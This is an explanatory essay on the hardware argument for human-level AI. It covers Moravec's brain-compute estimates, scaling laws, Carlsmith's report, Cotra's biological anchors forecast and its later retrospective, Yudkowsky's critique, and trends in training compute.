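# Whether growth in computing power leads to human-level AI by itself, and what counts as AGI

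## The argument that computing growth leads to human-level AI

The hardware argument holds that growth in computing power will lead to human-level AI. A human brain does a finite amount of calculation and the price of calculation falls exponentially, so on this view human-level AI arrives roughly when enough calculation becomes cheap, regardless of which companies exist at the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster machines, and predicted that cheap computers with the power of a brain would appear in the 2020s. He had sketched the same argument in 1977, when he expected such machines in ten years. The argument has also had persistent critics. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a LessWrong forum post, ranks its shortest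 form, "Moore's Law hence AI!", as the weakest argument on the pro-AI side.

In 2015 this argument concerned a distant prospect, but by late 2026 AI does a good deal of expert work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. In the same month, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a proof of that 1859 conjecture. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had found the proof with its model Claude. As recently as February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Performance remains uneven, though. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: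 The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46 per cent of them without help.

Human-level AI here means AI that performs as well as people over some stated set of tasks. The more common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), provisionally defined here as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. METR's *AGI* starts with nearly the same definition, then switches to a stricter one, under which AI must be able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even projects that last for months. The provisional definition doesn't specify which people the AI is compared with, how many tasks it must handle or how long those tasks are. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people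 typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He estimates that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Because the provisional definition could fit either, it leaves the date of AGI uncertain by several years and will need replacing.

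### Compute, training and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in floating-point operations per second. Writers in the 1990s often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, instead.

People often use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the growth of computing power. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that computing power can grow in ways other than shrinking transistors, and he restated the law as exponential growth in price-performance, the computing power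 that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The total compute in a project can grow faster than price-performance if spending also increases.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and running the model uses them, unchanged, to produce text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for how much computation each takes. For every token (a word or piece of a word), running takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training about 6. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and running it then takes 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token it writes. The model would have to write 60 billion tokens to use as much computation as its training did.

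Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, an agent or a reasoner, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reasoning models also use extra compute while answering, because they work through intermediate steps first. During 2025, a growing share of capability gains came from post-training and from compute used while answering, so the size of the pretraining run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

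Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. Technically it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts this loss from compute, model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with plenty of data and a model size that suits the budget, the loss follows a power law:

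L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each further 11 per cent cut in loss requires another tenfold increase in compute. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.12 with a thousand times and to 1.50 with a million times.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and later versions of the law build this in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can change from one range to the next. Extrapolation has also proved harder than people first hoped. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts that Pearce and Song traced disagreements between the main scaling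 studies to those studies' small-scale experiments, but its own tests found that the laws hold even for rigorously tuned models of a few million parameters. A more important limit for the hardware argument is that the law predicts loss, and no point on the curve corresponds to "human level". *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on actual tasks has turned out to be more difficult to predict than loss.

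A given amount of compute also achieves more as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, through better methods or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group, defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute, 10²⁴ FLOP used with it count as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 had roughly 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from about four years earlier. Epoch AI adds that most of the efficiency gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" something of a misnomer.

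Cheaper hardware and better methods multiply each other's savings. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes nanochat, a small open program that trains a model of the same ability for $48.

### The five premises

Few writers state every step of the hardware argument. In full it runs:

1. Human intelligence comes from a physical process that some finite amount of computation can match.
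2. The compute available keeps growing exponentially.
3. The amount needed will therefore become affordable.
4. Once it is affordable, someone will find the programs that use it.
5. So the outcome does not depend on any particular company or start-up.

Biology and physics support the claim that computation can match the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers's emulation argument, in *The Singularity* (2010), is that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. John Searle and Ned Block have objected that the simulation might lack a mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which seems right for a forecast of what machines will do. Roger Penrose has objected that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Chalmers replied that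 engineers could build machines that exploit the same processes. That reply defends the possibility of AI but not the hardware argument, because if Penrose were right, more FLOP on ordinary chips would never be enough. The premise that a finite amount of computation can match the brain also doesn't specify how much is needed. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is one of several widely differing estimates, all of which are consistent with the premise.

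Exponential growth cannot last for ever. Bostrom noted that physics limits how much a given volume can compute, and he trusted Moore's law to predict only about fifteen years ahead. But the argument needs growth to last only until the price reaches the threshold, and growth has continued so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

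Estimates differ on how cheap the hardware must be. Moravec set the mark at about $1,000, on the ground that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person. Katja Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, thought someone would build the machine by the time it cost $1 million, roughly the value of three years' work by a $50-an-hour worker who never slept. The gap between the two thresholds shifts the expected date by more than a decade. Both prices cover running a brain's worth of compute but not training, and an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't show how much compute training would need. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into every machine.

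The argument depends mostly on the claim that someone will find the right programs. In 1977 Moravec asked readers to suppose "that software development keeps pace". Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for neuroscience to learn enough about the brain's methods. Chalmers considered software the biggest bottleneck and hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020, made his estimate of how much computing power would suffice conditional on having "the right software, which may be very hard to create".

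The better case for the premise is economic. Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that since about 2001 he had expected compute and data to grow exponentially for decades. An algorithm that could use more of them would therefore become increasingly valuable, he reasoned, giving people a growing incentive to look for one. Each success would make compute and data more valuable and attract more investment. This is a good explanation of why people search for the programs, but price trends can't show how hard those programs are to find.

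The conclusion that no particular company matters needs more support than the earlier steps provide. Bostrom pointed to demand, arguing that every step towards more capable machines is profitable, that armed forces want them too, and that there is no natural stopping point. Legg pointed to research, where good ideas are often "in the air" and a scientist about to publish discovers that somebody else has nearly the same result. He also said that DeepMind may have sped things up a little, and that its larger teams could take on projects beyond many academic groups. Even if an outcome doesn't depend on any single company, it can still depend on there being companies of that kind, and on politics. Chalmers qualified his own forecast with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the technology.

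### What "by itself" can mean

The claim that computing growth leads to human-level AI by itself may mean only that a great deal of compute is necessary, and that cleverness cannot make up for too little of it. Moravec's history of the field supports this. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but falling budgets kept the machines that AI researchers used at about 1 MIPS, and progress nearly stopped. When their machines grew faster in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. The necessity reading requires a stronger form of the first premise, that some finite amount of computation is enough and a far smaller amount is not. Together with the premises about exponential growth and affordability, this gives a date when too little compute will stop being an obstacle. The necessity reading does not use the claims about finding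 programs or about companies, and it does not predict that human-level AI will arrive.

A much bolder reading holds that compute is sufficient. Grace described the possibility that the brain uses easy ideas, and that as soon as someone has the hardware "and tries a bit", the result is about as good as a brain. This reading keeps the first three premises but changes the fourth to the claim that the programs are already known or nearly trivial to find. The company would then hardly matter, since anyone with the money could do it. One commenter under the LessWrong post defended a version of this by citing AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that would perform optimally given unlimited compute, and arguing that some amount of hardware must therefore be enough. Another replied that the possibilities AIXI has to search multiply so fast that the visible universe probably could not power a reasonable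 version. So even if there is a threshold, it may be of no practical use.

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's supercomputer Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is evidence against the claim that more computing power is enough to produce human-level AI. The evidence is weak because Moravec's estimate may be too low, and because he had predicted that nobody would use such a machine to imitate a person.

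Most defenders of the argument need a reading between these, in which compute is sufficient given ordinary research effort. This reading takes all five premises as written. Moravec's account of computer chess shows that he had it in mind. Over forty years, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion through "a handful of good ideas", which people found by trial and error, and above all through a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. The ideas were indispensable, but he presents them as the kind that people find when enough of them keep trying with fast enough machines.

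If every breakthrough counts as "ordinary" once somebody has made it, the claim can't be proved wrong. For the claim to be testable, some breakthroughs have to count as evidence against it, such as a decisive idea that only one group was pursuing, or one that came decades after the hardware it needed was available.

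## How much computing human-level intelligence needs

To turn the hardware argument into a date, a forecaster has to know how much computing human-level intelligence needs. Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of vision. Biologists understood the retina better than most of the brain, and roboticists had already written programs that did a similar job, so he could compare the two directly.

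About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, showing whether it contains an edge or something moving, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. A robot vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec multiplied:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

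The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied again and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His hardware estimate therefore depends on an assumption about software, that programmers will find code for the rest of the brain as efficient as their edge detectors.

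Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two evenly matched and the estimate about right. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina-based estimate had been a hundred times larger, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have sounded just as plausible.

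Moravec based his forecast on the price trend. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS to run on in 1998, and reaching 100 million would take between 17 and 18 doublings. That would last until about 2016 at one doubling a year, 2024 at one every 18 months, or 2033 at one every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, and expected home computers to have the power before 2030. He was about right by his own figure of 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Instructions and floating-point operations are slightly different units, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

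### Whose computers set the pace

The forecast also depended on Moravec's claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked which researchers' machines Moravec meant. If progress depended on the median researcher's computer, funders could speed it up greatly by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the largest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how large that was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some groups had used Connection Machines, a type of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

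He also saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve the problems many researchers had chosen to work on. Progress had tracked machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but these researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to be limited by computing power. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had.

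Moravec answered that hardly any AI group had ever been able to afford a supercomputer. In *Power and Presence* (1998) he wrote that the price of AI researchers' machines fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. When he tried a Connection Machine in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS from its 4,096 processors, while the computer on his desk gave 20. Giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the other 1 per cent would have multiplied their computing power by 100, a gain of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic, the transfer would have sped up progress even with that cut.

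Moravec then worked through the trade-off between researchers and computers. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers would then have the necessary hardware in year 20. If their funder dismissed half of them and spent the money on computers, the rest would have it in year 19. A group of 125 would have it in year 17, and a group of ten, each with a $10 million machine, in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could find the programs in that time, because many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how fast a given mix of people and machines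 completes them.

Nobody had those numbers. Moravec still held that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", but his model included people as a second input, and there was no way to calculate how long their work would take.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, disputed Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed. He thought the retina was too specialised and too flat to represent the dense, three-dimensional cortex, so he counted signals instead. About 10¹⁴ links join small columns of cortical cells. At 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting spikes measures how hard the brain works, not how much useful computation it produces.

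Carlsmith took up the question much more thoroughly for Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, used four methods, which gave these ranges:

| Method | What it uses | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
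| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image-recognition network | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | From 10¹⁴ or less up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. He found it most plausible that a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes each second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. He was less certain about learning, but thought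 it might need less computing than ordinary signalling because many of the processes are slow. He expected the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little, since they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise.

In Carlsmith's version of Moravec's functional method, the estimate depends heavily on what one thinks the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure of 10⁹. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the ratio between them ranges from 10³ to 10⁶ depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. For the visual cortex, the larger region that processes what the eye sends, Carlsmith started from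 a network that recognises ten images a second using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess what share of the visual cortex does the same job and how much better it is than the network at that job, and he called those guesses "very made-up".

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that says erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by this principle is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain need not compute in anything like FLOPs, so this is not a strict upper limit, but most of the other figures are far below it.

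Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that the task takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He cautioned that estimates based on the brain can show how much computing is enough, but not the minimum needed, because the brain is the only example anyone has been able to examine.

In 2020 a V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000, performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. Nvidia's more recent B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, which is twenty times Moravec's figure and twice Carlsmith's central one. About 50 B200s reach the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and by that estimate it would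 take about 500 B200s to match the brain's memory. That is a small installation by the AI industry's standards, but buying the hardware would not by itself give a company human-level AI.

### Why running speed does not give the cost of training

Machine learning produces a program by training it, which means running it repeatedly while adjusting it. Carlsmith gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games.

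The computing needed for training depends on how much experience the system needs, which can't be estimated from the brain's speed alone. Suppose a system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and learns as efficiently as a person, from about 10⁹ seconds (some thirty years) of experience. Its training takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s about thirty years, or 1,200 such chips about ten days. If another system runs at the same speed but learns a billion times less efficiently, its training takes 10³³ FLOP, and the same 1,200 chips would need nearly 30 million years.

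Moravec allowed for the computing that training needs by assuming factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's. A machine of 10¹⁷ operations a second running for four months performs about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the computing in one human upbringing. This was a reasonable guess for 1998. In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, recalls that when Moravec began making these forecasts, a programmer wrote a chess program, perhaps tuned some values, and ran it. An enormous separate training phase came to seem necessary only after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, came to dominate the field.

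### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the cost of training in the forecast. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as people. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, lowered that figure for each later year to account for better algorithms, and found the year in which a developer could pay for the reduced amount.

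According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, guessing that human engineering is somewhat less efficient than nature. The AI would therefore run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At about 10 FLOP/s per parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. From earlier machine-learning projects, she estimated that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", which is how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company. She considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the training compute by a thousand.

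Her other anchors avoided the brain-sized network or changed its size. One was the computation in a human upbringing, the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above. Another was the computation in the whole of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at a time, each doing about 10⁵ FLOP/s on average, for a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The average is so low because nearly all those animals are tiny worms called nematodes. The last anchor treated the human genome as a program with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters that evolution trained with a very long horizon.

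| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight. It was only slightly more than the compute used to train GPT-3, and Alexander noted that if human-level AI took so little compute, OpenAI should have reached it by accident while making a prototype of GPT-4. The lifetime anchor also leaves out part of a person's training, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. The evolution anchor is too high, because engineers don't need to repeat every accident of natural history.

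In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the middle figure of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world had. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of national GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She weighted the anchors and combined them to put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

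Although the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, exponential growth in compute turns large factors into modest numbers of years. On Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.4 each year, so a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than eight years. Four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the growth rates and fairly little on the numbers that looked most absurd, such as the computing done by nematodes.

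### How one growth rate moved the date

One of those rates, the one for algorithmic progress, was far too low. Six years after the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs. Overall, she had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

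A simplified calculation shows what this does to the date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the number of years until a training run reaches a requirement *R* is

years = log₁₀(R / 10²³) / log₁₀(g)

For the middle anchor, 10³³ FLOP, the gap is a factor of 10¹⁰. At 3.6-fold growth a year, log₁₀(g) is 0.556, so the wait is 10 / 0.556, or about 18 years. The middle row of the table below changes only one of Cotra's inputs, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year.

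| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting algorithms only | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10.7-fold, later estimates for everything | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone moves the middle date seven years earlier, and correcting everything else moves it only one more. The date in the first row is earlier than Cotra's own median because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. With that slowdown, 10³³ FLOP comes within reach in about 2044 at her rate of algorithmic progress and in about 2032 at the later estimate of that rate, a difference of twelve years. The anchors that require more computing pushed her median later still.

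Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, fell by a factor of 44, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI as they can at a simple benchmark.

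The adjustment went the wrong way, but even the unadjusted study implies a gain of only about 70 per cent a year. Alexander attributes the rest of the shortfall to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while building the best language models was at the limit of what anyone could do.

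A sensitivity test should have revealed this, but the one Alexander tried in 2022 did not. He altered the weights, lowered the spending ceiling, slowed the fall in prices and set the halving time for algorithms at 18 months, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, and he never tried a halving time close to the true one of seven or eight months. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the problem more exactly. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, and objected that she had entered the main growth rates as single values instead of ranges. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

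The retrospective makes the correction look a little simpler than it was. Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, it gave 2030 as the date of AGI. Faster growth in compute and algorithms brought the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from the compute requirement, which Crox cut from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² after estimating how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. So the most accurate-looking version of the forecast now bases its compute requirement on the performance of existing AI instead of on the brain.

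### Whether the brain is a guide at all

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no correction would make the method work. He said the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted neatly on a graph. The brain's computing can be measured, but even a very detailed estimate of it does not settle the date.

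Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expected the same to be true of computation. The energy comparison looks sillier only because people know how both systems use energy. They do not know how a brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so they cannot infer one from the other.

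The analogy works well against Moravec's use of the brain as a target but less well against Carlsmith's more limited claim that a certain amount of computing would probably be enough with the right software. Carlsmith did not say that an AI would need as much computing as a brain, and Yudkowsky agreed that a mind could run on less. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do much in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. Yudkowsky also estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows. He objected to using an estimate of how much computing would be enough to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

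Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it supplies a rough upper bound. They argued that once somebody can afford one workable route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly get there by that route or a cheaper one, so new ideas can only bring the date forward. In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy makes the same reply, and Yudkowsky answers that the bound holds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. His imaginary opponent objects that if the route might not work at all, he cannot also say that 2050 is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this, but says that his claim that the method shows very little about the date is separate from his expectation, on other grounds, that AGI will come sooner.

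An estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI can bound its arrival date only if there is also a method known to keep improving as compute grows. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected a supercomputer of that speed before 2010. One existed by 2008, but it did not lead to human-level AI because nobody had a program that could turn that much computing into general intelligence. Moravec had no candidate for such a method in 1988, while Cotra had one in 2020, the neural network trained on large amounts of data.

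However, as Alexander noted, she settled on treating her dates as a central estimate, not just an upper bound, because she had found reasons to think them too late and reasons to think them too early. As a central estimate, 2052 now looks about twenty years too late, though it has not been proved wrong as an upper bound.

Yudkowsky also complained that the report's answer was suspiciously conventional. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years ahead. The report fits the rule well, since it came out in 2020 and gave a median of 2052. But the rule is weak evidence against the report, because a forecast can resemble earlier ones and still be right. Some earlier forecasts also don't fit the rule. Moravec in 1988 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001 both named dates 22 years away, though Kurzweil's was for a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain.

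Alexander's retrospective, published in February 2026, restarted the argument over who had won. He credited Cotra with the structure of the forecast, because progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, had been smooth enough to measure in effective FLOP, and had not needed the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought likely if AGI took decades. He also credited Yudkowsky with arguing soundly that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would pay off early or because people would find something better while they waited. Deep learning now seemed to be paying off early.

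Critics thought this far too kind to the report. They said the purpose of a forecast is accuracy, and the dialogue had pointed in the right direction while the report's 169 pages of modelling had not. They rejected Alexander's defence that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave a sensible one in the middle. Averaging removes random error from estimates that are each roughly sound, but if a method can produce a figure made up mostly of computation by nematodes, its more ordinary-looking figures are suspect too. They also disputed the claim that the paradigm had not changed. They argued that models now compute for longer while answering, which is a new way of using computing power, as Yudkowsky had said there would be. Alexander had accepted this as a real change in the trend, but one too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve powers of ten. Others added that long answers soon become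 expensive, which limits how far the technique can replace larger training runs.

Yudkowsky has been more accurate about the date so far, but his reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. The systems that now do expert work are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters to reduce error, and the design did not stall just past GPT-3 as he suspected it would. Cotra's framework gives a date near 2030 when given the right growth rate, but nobody could have derived that rate from the brain or from computing prices. The rate measures how quickly researchers find better methods, a quantity missing from Moravec's model when Hanson asked about it in 1998.

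## Why computing power grows and who pays for it

The second premise of the hardware argument, that compute keeps growing exponentially, has held so far. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. About half of notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so somebody may already have trained a model with more compute.

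Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing, which benefits any buyer. If computing power grows instead because a few organisations spend more every year, the growth lasts only as long as they are able and willing to keep increasing their spending.

### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

The compute in a training run is roughly the product of three things:

training compute = money tied up in chips × speed per dollar × length of the run

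The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than for notable models in general, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Factor | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Speed per dollar (price-performance), since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Length of the run, since 2020 | 1.4-fold |
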